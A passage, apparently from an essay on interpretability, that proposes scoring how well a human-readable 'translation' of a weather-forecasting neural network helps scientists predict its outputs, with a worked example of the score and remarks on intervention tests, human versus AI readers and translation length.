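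With a real network, one can test whether the translation helps people predict what the network will do. One group of scientists reads the translation, and a control group reads an equally fluent translation of a different network. Both groups predict the first network's output for new inputs. The benefit is

$$G = 1 - \frac{\text{error with the right translation}}{\text{error with the wrong one}}.$$

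If the groups' average errors are 4 and 10 hectopascals, $G$ is 0.6. The inputs should include cases where the network departs from textbook expectations, because otherwise readers could do well using only what they already know. Readers should also be tested on interventions. If the translation attributes a storm's depth to one group of activations, they should be able to predict what happens when someone changes those activations.

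The readers have to be people because an explanation that only another AI can apply doesn't solve Krenn's problem. Using a second AI system as the reader would be cheaper, though, and would catch many wrong translations. Even with human readers, a high $G$ would show only that people understand the network, not the atmosphere.

The translation's length also matters, because 500 pages might be accurate and still leave readers unable to anticipate anything. The translator could write versions of one, ten and a hundred pages, and researchers could measure $G$ for each. If readers are missing a concept, one page that introduces it might be enough. If the regularity is too complex to state briefly, $G$ would probably rise slowly with each added page until readers could no longer keep track of it all.
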